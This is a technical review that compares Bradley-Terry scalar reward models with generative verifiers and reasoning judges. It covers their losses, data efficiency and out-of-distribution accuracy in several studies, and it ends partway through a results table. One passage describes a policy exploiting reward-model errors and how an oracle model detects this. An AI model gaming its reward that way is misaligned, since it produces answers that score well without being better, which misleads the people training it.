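# Data efficiency and out-of-distribution generalization of generative verifiers and Bradley-Terry reward models

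## Scalar scores, verdict tokens and how generalization is measured

A reward model is a language model trained to judge answers, either by rating one answer to a prompt or by picking the better of two. Developers use reward models because a program can check whether code passes its tests, but can't check most of what they want from an assistant, such as tactful advice or clear explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. An optimizer then adjusts the assistant, called the policy, so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. Reward models can also be used without further training of the policy, as in best-of-n sampling, where the policy produces n answers to the same prompt and the reward model selects one.

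The usual reward model gives each answer a single number and learns from comparisons between answers, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A rival design, the generative verifier, has spread since 2024. It gives its judgment as text, like any other language model output. Its proponents claim that it learns from fewer human judgments and works better on prompts unlike its training data.

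### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

According to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), labelers create the training data by choosing between answers to a prompt, usually two. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, or have labelers rank four or more answers at once. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and each pair counts as one label.

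Human preference labels are expensive and noisy. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reward model for Meta's language model Llama 2 used 1 million preference comparisons. People also disagree with one another, which Lambert and colleagues report limits accuracy on several older test sets to between 60 and 70%. Many projects now replace the labelers with a strong language model, so a "preference label" in this literature often comes from a model rather than a person. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a judge model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores determine which answer is labeled as preferred.

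The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If answer 1 has score r₁ and answer 2 has score r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers the loss −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), averaged over all pairs, where r₁ is the score of the chosen answer and r₂ is the score of the rejected one. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the model's probability for the labeler's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The scores have no natural zero, because the loss depends only on the gap and adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

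*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases toward two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 0.69 means that about 69 of 100 randomly drawn annotators would choose answer 1.

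The same paper notes that reward modeling is an unusual use of the Bradley-Terry model. The method suits tournaments, where each player meets many opponents. A public arena that ranks chatbots, for example, had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward modeling, an answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. One comparison is not enough to estimate the answer's score, so the score has to come from features it shares with other answers, which the language model's internal representation supplies. How well a scalar model scores a new answer therefore depends on that representation and on how training has used it.

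### What goes in and what comes out

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden representation, and multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A scalar model replaces the matrix with a single vector u, the score head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward as the inner product ⟨u, h⟩, a single number, where h is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together. The score head usually starts from random values, so the reward is meaningless before training.

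A verdict-token model keeps the language model's output matrix, and its input includes a request for a verdict along with the answer. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) appends "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and a proposed solution, and trains the model to continue with "Yes" or "No". *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts two answers into one input with an instruction to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct letter, which is algebraically close to the Bradley-Terry loss. Because the starting model has already learned how words such as "Yes" and "better" are used, it can give sensible verdicts before training on any labels. Researchers call a language model that is prompted to judge, but not trained on preferences, an LLM-as-a-judge; this report calls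 it an untrained judge.

A reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict. Zhang and colleagues show why this can help with a school math problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each and are 20% off as a bundle. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. Their conventional verifier gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999, while their reasoning judge worked through the steps, found the error and gave it 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, and the conventional verifier was trained with a cross-entropy loss on single solutions marked correct or incorrect, so it is not a Bradley-Terry model.

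People or a stronger model can write the analyses used to train a reasoning judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) also has the judge sample its own analyses and uses the preference labels to separate those that led to the right verdict from those that did not.

Critique-augmented scalar models combine written critiques with a score head. In Ye and colleagues' version, an outside language model writes a critique of each answer, and the scalar model receives the prompt, answer and critique as one text. The loss is still Bradley-Terry, with a margin added for strong preferences. The outside model must also write critiques at test time. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the reward model writes the critique itself and then predicts the score from it. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu,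 Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same without a stronger teacher, keeping critiques only for pairs where the scores attached to them agree with the human label.

| Model type | Input | Output | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | Prompt, one answer | One number | The number itself |
| Verdict-token model | Prompt, one or two answers, a question | One token | Probability of the token |
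| Reasoning judge | Prompt, one or two answers, a question | Analysis, then a verdict | Probability of the verdict, or a share of votes |
| Critique-augmented scalar model | Prompt, one answer, a critique | One number | The number, sometimes averaged over critiques |
| Untrained judge | Prompt, one or two answers, a question | Verdict, with or without analysis | As for the trained generative verifiers |

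Names vary between papers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, classify both Zhang and colleagues' verifier and Ankner and colleagues' critique model as "generative RMs with scalar outputs". Razin and colleagues, however, treat a Yes-token model as a variant of the explicit reward model, the class that includes scalar models.

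A generative verifier is called "generative" because it generates a verdict on an answer. In statistics, a generative model instead describes how the data arise, which here would mean how good and bad answers come to be written. The implicit reward model is closer to this statistical sense. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the trained language model than under a reference copy. Razin and colleagues study the weaknesses of implicit reward models, but the fact that both designs use token probabilities is not enough reason to apply their findings to generative verifiers.

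### Turning a verdict into a score

A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two answers in the same input. Scalar models are almost always pointwise. They learn from pairs, but the network scores each answer separately and only the loss compares the scores. Generative verifiers can be pointwise or pairwise. A pairwise judge can notice that two answers differ in one line of arithmetic, which a pointwise model cannot do. But a pairwise judge does not score each answer on its own, and its preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which is impossible with scalar scores.

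A pointwise Yes/No verifier's score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In pairwise comparisons, models tend to favor an answer for its position, so Wang and colleagues run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and average the two probabilities. If the model prefers answer 1 with probability 0.8 when it appears first and 0.6 when it appears second, answer 1 scores 0.7 against answer 2. To rank a longer list, they pick one answer at random as the reference and score the others against it.

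A reasoning judge's result can vary between runs because each run can produce a different analysis. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 analyses and average the probability of "Yes" across them. Mahan and colleagues take a majority vote over 32 samples, so 24 votes for answer 1 give a score of 0.75. This score can take only 33 values, and the vote can end in a tie. The vote also requires 32 written analyses, while a scalar model needs one pass over each answer, so a comparison between the two changes both the amount of computation and the output format.

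Mahan and colleagues invert the Bradley-Terry formula to convert a probability p back into a score gap, r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.69 gives back the gap of 0.8. A pairwise judge can therefore replace a scalar model in reinforcement learning, provided there is a reference answer to compare each new answer with.

### The recurring datasets

Five collections of preference data appear again and again in the experiments.

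- UltraFeedback covers general instruction following. As *AIR* (2025) describes it, it has 63,967 prompts with four answers each from a range of models, and GPT-4 rated every answer on instruction adherence, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The original paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), checks a reward model trained on these ratings against four human-labeled sets.
- UltraInteract consists of multi-turn reasoning in math, code and logic. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which introduced it, trains on 220,000 pairs of multi-turn solution attempts.
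- Unified-Feedback is a large general-purpose pool of preference pairs, from which Wang and colleagues draw training subsets of 400,000 and 40,000.
- RewardBench is a test set by Lambert and colleagues with 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat (358 pairs of ordinary conversation), Chat Hard (456 trick questions and subtly wrong answers), Safety (740 pairs on refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones) and Reasoning (1,431 pairs of correct and faulty math or code).
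- HHH-Alignment is a test set of 221 pairs, with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The same dataset can yield different numbers of preference pairs. Mahan and colleagues use 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, while *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* uses 340,000, because each prompt has four rated answers, which yield up to six pairs. Chance can also affect results on small test sets. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on Chat Hard and about 3 on HHH-Alignment, so a lead of two or three points on either is weak evidence that one model is better.

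### Ranking accuracy and four kinds of test

Nearly all the comparisons use ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, whereas Ye and colleagues give it no credit. A judge with 70 correct verdicts, 10 ties and 20 errors in 100 pairs therefore scores 75% under the first rule and 70% under the second. The choice of rule hardly affects scalar models, whose scores almost never tie, but it can matter for a judge that gives whole-number grades.

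Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the test data relate to the training data. In-distribution tests use data from the same source as the training pairs, such as held-out UltraFeedback prompts for a model trained on UltraFeedback. These tests show whether the model has learned the labelers' preferences, but not whether it has learned something more general.

A token-level shift changes the surface form of a text but keeps its meaning. Razin and colleagues created one by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers in the UltraFeedback test set or translate them into French or Spanish. An accurate judge should rank the pairs as before. A domain shift changes the subject, as when they tested models trained on UltraFeedback's general prompts on math and code. The type of shift depends on both the training and test data. When Razin and colleagues trained on math problems instead, the math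 part of RewardBench became a token-level shift and UltraFeedback became a domain shift. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a single "out-of-distribution" accuracy on RewardBench combines shifts of different sizes, since the benchmark's Chat prompts are much more similar to UltraFeedback than its buggy code is.

Policy-induced shift comes from using the reward model. As the policy adapts to the scores, it produces unusually high-scoring answers that may be rare or absent in the training pairs. Best-of-n sampling produces this shift in a controlled form. Wang and colleagues measure how far the selected answers drift from the policy's ordinary ones as ln n − (n − 1)/n, a divergence between the two distributions. It is 0 for a single answer and about 4.5 when the reward model chooses among 244. In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes, and *GRAM-R²* (2025) tracks such a run with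 a separate "oracle" reward model, trained on preference data from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the reward being optimized rises while the oracle's score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, which ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs cannot reveal.

### Data efficiency

A method's data efficiency is measured by N(a, T), the number of preference labels it needs to reach accuracy a on test set T. One method is five times as efficient as another if it needs a fifth as many labels for the same a and T.

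A data-efficiency ratio should compare label counts at equal accuracy, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a scalar model reaches 74% after 20,000 labels and 75% after 80,000, while a generative verifier reaches 74% after 4,000. The ratio at 74% is five. Dividing 80,000 by 4,000 gives twenty, but most of that figure comes from the extra labels the scalar model needed to reach 75%, which the verifier never reached. Because learning curves flatten, the final gains in accuracy require the most labels, so comparing models at different accuracies can make the ratio almost arbitrarily large.

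The comparison also fails at low targets. If the untrained judge already scores 70% on T, the verifier needs no labels to reach 70%, and the ratio has no finite value. The judge's initial accuracy comes from the starting language model's earlier training, which may have used many human preferences. A fair count also needs a stated rule for critiques or analyses from a stronger model, which require no new preference labels but add outside judgment.

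### The two claims

Mahan and colleagues make the claim about transfer most directly. They write that reward models with an explicit score are accurate on familiar tasks but "struggle with robustness and generalization to out-of-distribution (OOD) data", and they propose a trained generative judge as the remedy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of conventional verifiers to the score head, which leaves the language model's ability to generate text unused. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise ranking loss gives a powerful network so strong a signal that it can overfit the training pairs. They think predicting a verdict from a longer and more varied input is harder, which pushes the model toward more general rules. They offer this as an explanation of their own preliminary comparison and do not claim to have isolated the cause.

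Papers give different reasons why a reward model might need fewer labels. Yu and colleagues write that standard scalar models "tend to be less data-efficient" because they fail to draw on what the language model already knows. Wang and colleagues add a training stage on unlabeled answers, after which they say fine-tuning on preferences "requires much less data". Ye and colleagues attribute better data efficiency to critiques. Yu's and Ye's models keep the score head and the Bradley-Terry loss, so evidence in their favor supports written critiques but provides little support for verdict tokens. Evidence for better transfer is also hard to attribute to verdict tokens alone. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge differs from a scalar model in its output, in seeing both answers together, in writing an analysis and in voting over 32 samples, and higher accuracy on RewardBench could come from any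 of these differences.

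## What changes when a verdict token replaces the score head

Output format is the easiest of these differences to study alone, because a verdict-token model writes no analysis. Two groups have trained scalar models and verdict-token models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language models. Wang and colleagues found that verdict-token models score two to three points lower than scalar models in-distribution and about six points higher on RewardBench. Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also found that verdict-token models are less accurate in-distribution, but after training on general preferences, these models were on average no more accurate than scalar models under token-level or domain shift. The disagreement is puzzling because replacing the score head with a verdict token changes the mathematics very little.

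### How close the two losses are

Wang and colleagues' verdict-token model reads the prompt and both answers, then computes a logit (a raw score, before conversion to a probability) for each letter. Call the logits Z_A and Z_B. If these are the only two tokens that count, the probability of "A" is

P(A) = e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B)) = σ(Z_A − Z_B).

If Δ is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's, the loss is −ln σ(Δ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a logit gap in place of a score gap.

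The equivalence also covers label smoothing, a common way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Instead of aiming for 100% on the correct letter, training aims for a share 1 − ε, and the wrong letter gets the remaining ε. The loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(Δ) − ε ln σ(−Δ).

Because σ(−Δ) = e^(−Δ) σ(Δ), the last logarithm equals ln σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting it and collecting terms gives

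L = −ln σ(Δ) + εΔ.

With Δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the Bradley-Terry part is 0.37 and the extra term is 0.08, so the loss is 0.45. The extra term penalizes confidence; without it, the loss would keep falling as the gap grows. With ε = 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33 at Δ = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model gives the correct letter a probability of 90%. By Δ = 4, the loss has risen to 0.42.

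A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter contains one more term, −ln(P(A) + P(B)), which trains the model to answer with one of the two letters. Once the model does so reliably, this term is close to zero.

Smoothing can't explain the six-point gain, because Wang and colleagues trained their plain verdict-token model without it. Adding standard smoothing to that model raises RewardBench accuracy from 80.0 to 80.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 78.8 to 79.0% for the 3-billion one. Their own variant of smoothing brings the smaller model to 80.2%. They report no scalar model trained with smoothing, although the formula would apply equally well to a score gap. In their full model, which adds training on unlabeled answers, RewardBench accuracy is highest at ε = 0.1, while in-distribution accuracy peaks near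 0.01. Stronger regularization thus improves transfer but lowers in-distribution accuracy somewhat, as did replacing the score head with a verdict token.

### What the token does change

The verdict is also a linear readout of a hidden representation, just like a scalar score. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden representation h with one row of the output matrix, so

Z_A − Z_B = ⟨U_A − U_B, h⟩,

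where U_A and U_B are the rows for the two letters. The vector U_A − U_B does the same job as the score head u. Pretraining has already shaped it, however, while a new score head usually starts from random values.

The more important change may be what h represents. A scalar model computes its gap as ⟨u, h₁ − h₂⟩, so it can't compare the answers until it has compressed each one into a vector. The pairwise verdict-token model has one vector for the whole text, including both answers, so its layers can compare them before the readout. This advantage comes from the paired input, so a model with a score head could have it too.

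The pretrained readout is not very accurate on its own, at least in Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mahan and colleagues found that, without training or written reasoning, this model gave the right verdict on only 60.6% of RewardBench. Much of a verdict-token model's accuracy therefore comes from training, although a sensible starting point could still affect what the model learns from its labels.

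### A six-point gain on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both kinds trained for one epoch, or about 1,560 updates, with the same learning rate (10⁻⁵) and batch size (256). The figures below are accuracies in percent for versions trained without the paper's unlabeled pretraining or added regularization.

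| Starting model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | Verdict token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | Verdict token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The RewardBench result is the most convincing. The verdict token leads by 5.9 points for the 8B model and 6.0 for the 3B model, and the standard error of each average is a little under one point. It also leads in every category at both sizes, though by very different amounts. For the 8B model, the biggest lead is on ordinary Chat (88.6% against 80.7%). For the 3B model, the biggest is on Reasoning (71.1% against 61.1%), and the Chat lead is only 1.3 points. The paper gives one figure per model and no spread over repeated training runs, so some of this unevenness could be chance.

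The other two columns are weaker evidence. The verdict-token models lead by 4.3 and 1.1 points on HHH-Alignment, but the test set is too small for these leads to be strong evidence. The smaller verdict-token model is behind on harmlessness, at 75.5% to 79.8%, but offsets this with a higher score on honesty. The scalar model leads in-distribution by 2.5 and 3.0 points on a test of 1,000 pairs, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

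Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting under the ranking loss. They think the verdict-token model's harder training samples help prevent it. Their derivation makes the loss an unlikely cause, because the plain verdict-token model minimizes the same function of Δ. Harder samples could still be a cause, but their difficulty comes from the paired input and the instruction, and the paper does not test a scalar model that reads the same text.

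The verdict-token model also has a small advantage at test time, because it judges each pair in both orders and averages the results. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that averaging gives a slight but consistent improvement over judging in either order alone, so averaging probably accounts for only a small part of a six-point lead.

### How one training step spreads to other answers

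Razin and colleagues analyze theoretically how one training step on a single preference pair changes the score of an answer the model was not trained on. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the hidden representations and train only the final layer, which is the score head in a scalar model and the output matrix in a verdict-token model.

Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, each read together with its prompt, and let h̄ be the representation of the unseen answer. In a scalar model, the step adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to the score head. Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The unseen answer's score changes by

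ηg ⟨h̄, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

When a scalar reward model trains on a chosen and a rejected answer, another answer's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The words in the answers matter only through their effect on the representations. If the starting language model represents a paraphrase much like the original, what the scalar model learns about one carries over to the other.

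Their verdict-token model is a pointwise Yes/No verifier that uses Zhang and colleagues' question, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The loss for a preference pair is

−ln P(Yes | chosen answer) − ln P(No | rejected answer).

The general formula for its learning step involves the model's full distribution over next tokens. It becomes much simpler if the model puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No". Let p⁺, p⁻ and p̄ be the probabilities of "Yes" for the chosen, rejected and unseen answers. To first order in the learning rate, the unseen answer's score then changes by

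2η p̄(1 − p̄) [(1 − p⁺)⟨h̄, h⁺⟩ − p⁻⟨h̄, h⁻⟩].

Similarity to the chosen answer again raises the score and similarity to the rejected answer lowers it, but the two answers can now have different weights. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the chosen answer and 0.6 for the rejected one. The weights in the brackets are then 0.1 and 0.6, so the step mostly trains the model to mark the rejected answer as bad. A Bradley-Terry step with the same logits would give both answers a weight of 0.14, because that weight depends only on the gap between the logits, which already favors the chosen answer. If the model still gives much of its probability to other tokens, the rejected answer's term can change sign, so that similarity to a rejected answer raises the score.

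In implicit reward models, by contrast, a training step that raises the score of a chosen answer can lower the score of its paraphrase. These models are used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An implicit reward depends on the probability of every token in the answer, so the effect of a training step on an unseen answer depends on how each of its tokens compares with each token of the training answers. When two tokens differ, their contribution to the score change can be negative even if the surrounding text means the same thing.

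Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They trained four small language models to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" over answers expressing disagreement, then tested them on rewordings such as "My response would be certainly". The implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly but got only about 2% of the reworded pairs right. Scalar models and verdict-token models ranked all the reworded pairs correctly.

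The theory explains what scalar and verdict-token models have in common, but it does not predict which will transfer better. It also assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, whereas if scalar training overfits, as Wang and colleagues propose, it presumably does so by distorting those representations. Razin and colleagues train all parameters in their experiments, so their measured accuracies test the overfitting explanation better than the theory does.

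### A tie after training on general preferences

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset for testing reward models on math. They trained for five passes over the data and repeated every run with three random seeds.

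The paper's tables compare scalar models with implicit ones and, separately, verdict-token models with implicit ones. Only the charts show scalar and verdict-token accuracies together, and they break the results down by language model, so comparing the averages requires combining the tables. The implicit models' results are identical in both comparisons, which indicates that the test sets match and that the other two columns can reasonably be compared. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the six language models.

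| Trained on | Tested on | Type of test | Scalar | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased answers | Token-level shift | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | French answers | Token-level shift | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish answers | Token-level shift | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | Domain shift | 51.3 | 49.7 |
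| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain shift | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain shift | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| RewardMATH | Paraphrased answers | Domain shift | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| RewardMATH | French answers | Domain shift | 48.4 | 55.2 |
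| RewardMATH | Spanish answers | Domain shift | 48.5 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain shift | 60.4 | 64.5 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar models lead the verdict-token models by 3.8 points in-distribution. Their averages are almost equal under token-level shift (66.5% for scalar models and 66.6% for verdict-token models) and domain shift (62.1% and 61.6%). Both kinds do no better than guessing on RewardBench math, while the implicit reward models reach 73.7%.

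The differences on single test sets are too small to interpret. Each set has 200 pairs, so one model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The spreads in the paper are much smaller because they measure only variation between random seeds, not variation from the choice of test pairs.

The results are less consistent when the models are trained on math. The verdict-token models are five to seven points better on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but the versions contain the same 200 prompts and differ only in how the answers are worded, so they are not four independent confirmations. The accuracies are also very low. A reward model that picks the better answer 54% of the time has little practical use, even if it beats one that scores 49%.

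On RewardBench math, which is much closer to the training data, the scalar models win 98.8% to 91.8%. They do slightly better there than on held-out problems from their own training set. They may have learned a cue that separates good from bad solutions more cleanly in RewardBench, in which case part of their lead reflects how the benchmark was built.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a model scores two answers. Razin and colleagues measure the average gap between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all scores on the test set. After math training, this margin under domain shift is 0.76 for scalar models and 0.25 for verdict-token models, which tend to give both answers nearly the same score. According to earlier theoretical work by the same group, small margins slow down reinforcement learning, so a verdict-token model could rank unfamiliar answers slightly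 better and still be harder to train a policy with.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the scalar model is better in-distribution after training on general preferences. Their test sets for transfer barely overlap, since Razin and colleagues used only the math and code parts of RewardBench and left out Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, where Wang and colleagues' 8B model gained 4.7 to 7.9 points. On code, the verdict token is more accurate in both of Razin and colleagues' training settings. The clearest conflict is on math after general training, where Razin and colleagues found no gain and Wang and colleagues found a gain of five to ten points for math and code combined.

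Paired input is the most obvious candidate explanation for the rest. Wang and colleagues changed the output and the input together, whereas Razin and colleagues kept one answer per input. The table below shows which combinations of input and output researchers have trained.

| Input | Score head | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Wang and colleagues; Razin and colleagues; Mahan and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
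| Both answers | Mahan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues; Mahan and colleagues |

Mahan and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of paired input from that of the verdict token. They trained three models on the same UltraFeedback pairs: a Bradley-Terry model, a verdict-token model, and PairRM, an earlier design that reads both answers together but does not give its judgment as a word. All three scored about 73 to 74% in-distribution, and the verdict-token model scored highest on RewardBench, at 78.9%. This suggests that paired input does not fully explain the verdict-token model's lead, although the result comes from a single starting model.

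*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* reports that its pairwise generative model beat a conventional pointwise model both in-distribution and on the paper's out-of-distribution data, but the two were about equal on RewardBench. A model that reads both answers and gives its verdict as a token therefore does not necessarily score higher on that benchmark.

Razin and colleagues' comparison has a different confound, because their two kinds of model use different losses. Their scalar models are trained only to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, while their verdict-token models are trained to label every chosen answer correct and every rejected answer incorrect. If both answers are good, and the "Yes" logit exceeds the "No" logit by 3 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 because the ranking is right. The Yes/No loss is 2.18, almost all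 of it because the model favors "Yes" for the rejected answer, even though that answer is good.

It is unclear how much this should matter. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons between losses on pairs and losses on single answers and finds no consistent winner. Pairwise training helped in studies of math reasoning and speech quality, but neither approach was reliably better on Atari games. The pointwise losses in these comparisons fitted numerical targets such as returns, so the results may not carry over to Yes/No labels. Still, the in-distribution results are consistent with the idea that the Yes/No loss does harm when preferences are relative. The verdict-token models do worse than scalar models on UltraFeedback, where a rejected answer can still be good, and slightly better on math, where a solution is usually either right or wrong.

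The wording of the question could produce the same pattern. "Is the answer correct?" suits a math problem but not a request for a poem or for advice. Wang and colleagues ask which answer is better in quality, relevance and clarity, criteria close to what the labels measure. A verdict-token model can benefit from what its starting model learned about words such as "correct" only if the question matches the labels.

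The training setups also differ greatly. Compared with Razin and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, Wang and colleagues used 200 times as many pairs, a learning rate ten times as high, and one pass over the data instead of five. Reducing the data to 40,000 pairs would probably not remove the conflict by itself, because Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in a preliminary test that included a subset of that size. Nobody has shown whether the pattern persists at 2,000 pairs.

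The results after repeated passes are harder to reconcile with the overfitting explanation. After five passes, Razin and colleagues' scalar models ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. If scalar models transfer badly because they fit the training pairs too closely, these models should have fallen well behind. They did not after training on UltraFeedback, but they did fall behind on general prompts after training on math, so overfitting may matter more when the training data are narrow.

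The choice of language models seems to be a minor factor, since Razin and colleagues' six models include both of the ones Wang and colleagues started from. The other four have 3 billion parameters or fewer. Averaging over all six could hide a gain that only the Llama models show, but size alone is a poor explanation because Wang and colleagues' lead on RewardBench is as large for the 3B model as for the 8B one.

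### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use one recipe to train all four combinations of input (one answer or both) and output (score head or verdict token). Every model would read the same question after the answers, so that the verdict-token models differed from the score-head models only in answering it with a token. Every model would use the Bradley-Terry loss, which for the pointwise verdict-token model would apply to the difference between the two answers' Yes–No logit gaps. The models that read both answers would judge each pair in both orders.

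A paired-input model whose score head is initialized to U_A − U_B gives exactly the same ranking as the verdict-token model before training. A stricter comparison would test this head against a randomly initialized one, with the same input and loss, to show how much the pretrained readout contributes.

If both paired-input models beat both pointwise models by about six points on RewardBench, the gain comes from seeing the answers together. If the verdict-token models lead whether they read one answer or two, the gain comes from the pretrained readout. If only the paired verdict-token model leads, the two changes work only in combination. Testing all four combinations at 2,000 and 400,000 pairs, with one and five epochs and three random seeds, takes 48 training runs per starting model and would also answer the questions about data size and epochs.

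A much smaller test would add one model to Wang and colleagues' setup, a score head that reads both answers and the instruction. If it also reached about 80% on RewardBench, the gain would not depend on the verdict token.

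## Training a judge to reason before its verdict

A reasoning judge can work through the answers in writing before its verdict, instead of having to compare them entirely inside the network and output one token. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that a reasoning judge trained on grade-school math could also pick out correct solutions to harder competition problems. Their training relied on full reference solutions, which don't exist for most requests to an assistant. Mahan and colleagues followed in October with a method that needs only preference labels. Their paper is the source of the claim that reasoning judges match Bradley-Terry models on familiar prompts and beat them on unfamiliar ones.

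### Learning from its own analyses

The method adapts STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a technique that trains a model on its own successful attempts at a problem. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a prompt to compare two answers and finish with "A" or "B". Training runs in three rounds, each on a fresh third of the preference pairs:

1. The current judge writes an analysis and a verdict for each pair.
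2. A program checks the verdict against the label.
3. The judge trains on the checked analyses, and the updated judge begins the next round.

Mahan and colleagues tried two versions of the third step. STaR-SFT (supervised fine-tuning) discards the analyses that led to a wrong verdict and trains the judge to reproduce the rest. STaR-DPO also learns from the failures. If c is an analysis with a correct verdict and w is one with a wrong verdict, its loss is

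−ln σ(β [ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) − ln(π(w)/π₀(w))]),

where π is the probability that the judge gives to the whole text, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is 1. Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of c and halves that of w, the bracket becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, applied to the judge's analyses instead of the answers under review.

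Learning from failures made a large difference. STaR-SFT finished at 67.4% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, no better than the untrained judge's 67.8%, while STaR-DPO reached 73.9%. STaR-SFT probably changed little because it trains the judge on text it already tends to write. Neither version checks the analysis, so a poor argument that happens to reach the correct verdict counts as a success.

### General preferences and reasoning problems

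The table compares STaR-DPO with the untrained judge, which also writes an analysis, and with two models that do not write one. Figures are accuracies in percent, and a dash marks a result the paper shows only in a chart.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bradley-Terry | Verdict token | STaR-DPO | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
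| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | – | 78.9 | 81.9 | 77.8 |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract | about 94 | about 94 | 90.2 | 68.8 |
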